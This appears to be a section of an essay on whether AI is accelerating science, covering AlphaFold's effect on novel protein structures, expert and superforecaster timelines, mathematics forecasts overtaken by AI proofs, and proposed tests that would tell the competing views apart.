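In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) examined 245,396 experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank. They called a structure novel if nobody had deposited one for a similar protein more than a year earlier. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The fall stopped after AlphaFold 2 appeared, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold and in proteins for which its predictions are reliable.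 Research on previously neglected human genes also rose by 29% relative to 2020.

Sun and colleagues explain the difference between tools with a simple ratio. Let z be how far a project lies from what the field already knows, and h(z) the chance of success as researchers see it. The benefit of an AI tool at that distance is

r(z) = h(z) with the tool / h(z) without it

Suppose a tool raises the chance of success from 60% to 66% for a familiar protein and from 10% to 30% for an unfamiliar one. It multiplies the chance by 1.1 for the familiar protein and by 3 for the unfamiliar one, so some researchers will move to unfamiliar proteins. If familiar proteins had the larger proportional gain, the same reasoning would predict that research would narrow towards them. AlphaFold helps most with unfamiliar proteins because it learned rules of folding that hold well beyond the examples in its training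 data. A language model that suggests popular hypotheses probably helps most with familiar topics.

Mathematicians can count solutions to a list of open problems. The closest biologists come to a similar count of discoveries is perhaps the archive of protein structures. Judging by the archive, AI has changed which proteins people study more than how many structures they solve. But the archive contains almost no evidence about the AI scientists of 2026, because researchers typically take 11 months from collecting their data to depositing a structure, which becomes public about five months later. If AI began to speed up this work in the summer of 2026, the first signs would appear in the archive towards the end of 2027.

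## Forecasts for the early 2030s and the tests that would tell the views apart

Records such as the protein archive will take years to show what the AI scientists of 2026 have changed. Until then, any picture of science in 2033 has to rely on forecasts. Forecasters have said a lot about when AI will match human researchers, but very little about how much it will then speed up science.

### When AI might match researchers

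On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and four colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. They mean roughly the point when an AI company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

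The report that did most to change their minds came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the gain. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this amounts to a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. This is one of very few published estimates of acceleration in the sense used here, and it comes from a field where nearly every experiment runs on a computer. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their own model, the chance of such a large speedup by November was under 4%. Either AI sped up research more than they expected, or METR's estimate is too high. METR would not be surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3-fold to threefold, so the second explanation is quite possible.

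The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) expects slower progress. Its members include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, and it also polls superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May in which respondents estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and the year this would happen. To qualify as AGI, a commercial system must outperform 90% of professionals on nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

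The median expert put the chance of AGI at 80%. If AGI arrives, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians of 80% and 25% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so the typical expert thinks AGI by 2033 is unlikely.

Other forecasts fall in between. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog puts the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, at February 2033 as of September 4, 2026. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) says that by April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted that AGI would arrive within five years.

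These dates range from 2027 to 2050, partly because each group defines the milestone differently. LEAP's definition covers only non-physical work, so a system could meet it without making any experiment faster.

### Forecasts about science itself

LEAP asked about science more directly between August 18 and September 15, 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports these medians from the 277 experts who answered.

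| Question | 2027 | 2030 | Middle half of experts, for 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI will solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem | 10% | 20% | 10% to 50% | 60% |
| Share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs | 1.6% | 5% | 2.2% to 10% | 25% |
| Share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that engage with AI | Not asked | About 30% | 15% to 50% | Not asked |

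The drug forecast fits the view that experiments determine how fast science advances. One expert noted that when the survey ran, no AI-discovered drug seemed to have started the last and largest stage of human trials. For 2040, the 58 superforecasters were more hopeful than the experts, with a median forecast of 45%.

But the share of sales from AI-discovered drugs doesn't measure acceleration. If every company switched to AI and still brought out the same number of drugs each year, the share would reach 100% and patients would be no better off. Similarly, the experts expect the share of papers that engage with AI to rise tenfold from about 3% between 2022 and 2030, but that could happen without science moving any faster.

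LEAP also asked panellists to forecast what share of the panel will agree, at the end of 2030, that AI still has various serious limitations. The experts' median forecast was 55% for poor metacognition (which includes not knowing what one doesn't know), 50% for a limited ability to generalise, and 30% for shallow reasoning. LEAP did not ask about choosing research questions or forming new concepts, where the sceptics think AI falls short.

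In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) surveyed 339 experts and found that the vast majority of forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies say. They attribute about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty, so the panel's median alone leaves out a good deal of doubt.

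### The record in mathematics

Forecasts about AI and mathematics have already met their test, and nearly all of them were much too slow.

| Forecaster | When | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves an open problem of the Millennium kind in about 2054 (median) | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof appeared in September 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2025 | His company and a team of mathematicians solve a Millennium problem within 12 to 18 months | OpenAI got there first, after 20 months |
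| President of the Clay Mathematics Institute | June 2025 | AI is "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems | The same proof appeared 15 months later |
| LEAP's experts | August to September 2025 | 20% chance by 2030 | The same proof appeared about a year later |
| Terence Tao | October 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis needs something beyond current AI | Alpöge announced a proof five weeks later |
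| Metaculus | November 2026 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035 | Alpöge announced it within days |

The first of these comes from a survey of researchers who had published at leading conferences. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the survey with what followed. The researchers' median implied a wait of about 29 years, but the actual wait was 21 months. Benjamin Todd, a LEAP panellist, had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. He had also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

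Zador reports Tao's remark second-hand, having heard it on a podcast. Tao added that people and AI together might make further progress on the problem around 2050. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) calls the proof a "huge surprise", even after OpenAI's mass release in October. Mowshowitz notes that the Metaculus forecast was in the 2040s as recently as July. He thinks the 2035 figure is slightly unfair to the forecasters, many of whom rarely update their entries, but that no up-to-date figure would have been anywhere near 2026. Claude did no better, putting the chance of such a proof within 40 days at 0.05%.

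One in five events forecast at 20% should happen, so a single such event doesn't prove the forecast wrong. The rows of the table also aren't independent, because most of them reflect the same mistake about how quickly AI would learn to prove things. But the mistake was large, and people with very different backgrounds made it in the same direction.

The skeptics wrongly assumed that the famous problems needed more than new combinations of known ideas. LEAP's low forecasters wrote that Millennium problems need "deep conceptual breakthroughs", and one expert said that AI could apply known techniques but only get results that top mathematicians would find very easy. In early 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that models had not really solved any problem that required creativity, and that he doubted they had raised mathematicians' productivity by more than a percent or two. These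 descriptions of AI may have been fair at the time.

Litt came closer than most to saying what would change. He thought the main obstacle, in mathematics as in other fields, was that models couldn't do tasks that take a person six months. Some others with low forecasts thought a 2027 award almost impossible whatever AI could do, because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize.

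### Optimistic forecasts that failed

Forecasts of what AI would do outside tests have often been too fast. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the loudest public predictions. By September 4, five had come due, and four of those had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
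- Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

Only one of the five forecasts came true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The five are a poor sample because they were chosen for the attention they attracted, and none of them concerns scientific discovery. Still, the correct forecast was about a task with a marking scheme, and three of the four failures were about jobs.

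Some of the failed forecasts were off mainly in their timing. By January 2026, AI had reached Amodei's 90% for Anthropic's own products, though that is only one company. Todd suggests that whatever company leaders say will happen in six months tends to take six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. If this rule held over longer periods, which nobody has tested, the dozens of Nobel-worthy breakthroughs that Kohli expects by about 2031 would arrive between 2031 and 2041.

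*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, has held up better than most forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in which the group behind the scenario grades its own work, finds that events have moved about 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described, so a year in the scenario has taken about 13 to 17 months. The group thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

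### What the errors imply where there is no checker

People underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks a computer can score, and some company leaders overestimated how fast that improvement would change the world. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds the same split in Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier predictions, *What 2026 Looks Like*, where the technical forecasts mostly held up but the political and cultural ones mostly did not.

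In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) attributes AI's speed in mathematics to checkable proofs that need no experiments and to the large digital literature. He still finds AI inadequate for tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world or have little data. Drug development has all three difficulties. Most research on AI itself has far fewer, which is presumably why METR could already see a speedup there.

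The surprise in mathematics should therefore change forecasts more for fields where more of the work is thinking. Suppose a forecaster expected AI to take over the thinking in drug research in 2045, but it does so in 2027. Thinking took two years of the ten-year project described earlier, so the forecaster would be 18 years wrong about AI but at most two years wrong about how long the project takes.

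The implications of the errors for research taste and new concepts are less clear. The people who doubted that AI could develop them often also doubted that it could prove the Riemann hypothesis, so their confidence now deserves less weight. But AI may still fail to develop them, because the method that worked for proofs needs a way to score results, and nobody has a good one for taste.

Some people have already over-corrected. In the week after the Riemann proof, traders on a prediction market raised their estimate of the chance that the P versus NP problem would be solved before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. The problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low. A proof of one hard theorem is some evidence that AI can prove another, but most of the problems OpenAI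 tried in October are still open.

### A model that knows only the physics of 1911

An experiment might settle whether AI can have deep insights, which better forecasts would not. Demis Hassabis has proposed training a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. The test is attractive because everyone agrees that general relativity was a deep insight, and nobody could say afterwards that the problem had turned out to be easy. It also avoids waiting to find out whether a new idea matters.

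However, a 1911 cutoff would not test the step that sceptics care about most, which is arriving at the equivalence principle. Einstein published that principle in 1907 and a paper on how gravity bends light in 1911, so the model could read about both. It would still have to find the equations, but Zahavy already grants that a language model could plausibly do that. To test the earlier step, the text would have to stop before the end of 1907.

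Researchers have begun to build such models for other purposes. In December 2025, the economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth and his colleagues announced Ranke-4B, a family of small models for studying how people in the past saw the world. Each has 4 billion parameters and was trained from scratch on about 80 billion tokens of old text. The earliest version's training text ends in 1913, which makes it even less suitable for Hassabis's purpose, because Einstein and Grossmann published their first, flawed version of general relativity that year.

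Too little old text survives in digital form to train a strong model. Qwen3, whose design Ranke-4B uses, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, 450 times as many as Ranke-4B. If Ranke-4B failed to find general relativity, the most likely reason would be that it is a weak model, since a modern model of the same size couldn't do research at that level either. A failure would be informative only if the model could first solve the exercises that a good physics student of the time could.

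A success could be misleading too, because later knowledge can leak into the training text. Libraries misdate books, and publishers add modern prefaces to old ones. If one token in a million came from after the cutoff, a collection of this size would contain 80,000 such tokens, enough for all of Einstein's popular book on relativity. Developers could also let in modern ideas when they later train the model to hold a conversation.

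Researchers can also give away the answer in the prompt, for example by asking whether gravity and acceleration might be the same thing. Even asking for a new theory of gravity is a large hint, because in 1907 few physicists thought gravity was the problem to work on. And if researchers collect 10,000 answers and pick the one that resembles general relativity, they are supplying the judgement they meant to test. A fairer procedure would give the model the physics journals of the day, ask what is most worth working on, and have it commit to its few best ideas before anyone who knows the answer looks at them. Researchers should also repeat the test on other discoveries, since one success could be luck.

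Tests with a recent cutoff avoid the shortage of text. In PreScience, a test from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), models forecast which researchers will work together, which earlier papers they will draw on, what they will contribute and how much influence their work will have. When Ai2 chained these steps to simulate 12 months of AI research, the simulated papers were less varied and less novel than the ones people wrote. The weak point was the contributions, rather than the choice of teams or earlier work. This agrees with the result of *IdeaTaste*. But both tests measure AI against a year of ordinary research, which may contain no deep insight.

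If a model with a sound 1907 cutoff arrived at the equivalence principle, Zahavy's claim about language models would be very hard to defend. The result would be much weaker evidence about the speed of science in 2033, because ideas can take years to test. Einstein had the idea in 1907, but astronomers didn't confirm that gravity bends starlight by the amount he predicted until 1919.

### Discovery claims that outsiders can't test

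Many claims about AI discoveries have similar problems, and outsiders usually can't check for them. Elchanan Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that such claims often fail Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific statement be refutable. Companies don't let outsiders search their training data, so nobody can rule out that the model had read the supposed discovery in another language or in different words. They also keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat the result. Few publish the conversations that led to a discovery, so readers can't tell how much the scientists contributed through their prompts. And they seldom report failed attempts, or what the same people could have done in the same time without AI.

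Mossel's main case is a 2025 project in which Tao and researchers at Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve on 67 research problems. He praises the choice of problems and the limited time, which made the project resemble real research. But the published results left out the full history of prompts and failures and the total computing used. He also worries that insights could have passed between the many people working at once, so separate discoveries may not have been independent.

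He proposes that anyone making such a claim also publish the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself, and the full record of prompts and replies. Companies are very unlikely to do this for their best models, because that would mean giving away their main product.

"Refutability" is probably the wrong name for the problem, which is usually that outsiders lack the means to check claims that could be checked. For example, someone can refute a claim of novelty by finding an earlier source, as people did within hours for the Erdős problem that Erdős had already solved. The results since February have also weakened Mossel's first worry for mathematics, because there was no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to memorise. A model could still have read the main ideas somewhere, though, and the worry about prompts still applies because Alpöge's letter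 is the main account of who thought of what.

His point about comparisons matters most for measuring acceleration. An easier remedy than full disclosure would be to randomly assign research projects to teams with and without the newest AI, then compare their progress after two years. Funders could start such trials in 2027 and have results before 2030.

### What each view predicts

A good test is an observation that people could make by about 2033 and that the three positions predict differently. Many of the events that will get the most attention won't distinguish the positions. AI will probably prove more famous conjectures, but Wolf expected elegant proofs all along, and people who stress experiments never denied that AI could do mathematics. Raminderpal Singh, writing in the trade publication Drug Target Review, considers results from the last stage of trials the definitive test of whether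 AI can transform drug development, but all three positions allow for one successful AI-designed drug. It would be more informative if 20 such drugs entered human trials and six reached patients, when about two normally would.

The best way to tell the first two positions apart is to see whether AI produces new concepts and questions. For one to count, the AI must have come up with it without being led to it, so the developers would need to publish the prompts, as Mossel recommends. Other scientists must also use it for their own purposes. Mathematicians can do that within a few years, but physicists may need an experiment first. The kind of system will also matter, because Wolf and Zahavy limit their claims to current methods. If a system with a new design succeeds in 2032, that would not refute them.

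Counting landmark discoveries would distinguish a large acceleration from both other positions. Amodei estimates that landmark laboratory tools appear in biology about once a year. That rate would produce about four from 2030 through 2033, while a tenfold acceleration would produce 40. If such discoveries arrive at random, the chance of getting 12 or more at the old rate is about one in 1,000, so even a threefold acceleration should be visible in four years. Useful tools spread quickly, so biologists could identify them without waiting for Nobel committees. Laboratories around the world were editing genes with CRISPR within about two years of the 2012 proposal.

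If these things don't happen, that will be evidence against a large acceleration by the early 2030s, but only weak evidence against the possibility of machine insight. An AI's ideas might take decades to spread, as Galois's did.

| Observation | Could be seen by | Large acceleration | Insight needs human intuition | Experiments and institutions set the pace | Separates the views? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
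| Several independent groups of mathematicians adopt a concept that an AI introduced unprompted | 2029 | Yes | No | Possible | Yes, the first two |
| A question that an AI posed opens a field with its own literature | 2031 | Yes | No | Possible, but slow to spread | Yes, the first two |
| Experiments confirm a new principle, not just a new case of an old one, that an AI proposed | 2032 | Yes, several | No | One or two at most | Yes |
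| Several drugs for non-urgent diseases go from first human trial to approval in under three years | 2031 | Yes | No prediction | No, unless regulators reform first | Yes, the first and third |
| Biologists gain 12 or more major new tools in four years | 2034 or 2035, for tools from 2030 to 2033 | Yes, perhaps 40 | No | No | Yes, the first from the others |
| An AI-designed drug succeeds in a large final trial | 2029 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
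| AI proves another famous conjecture | Any time | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
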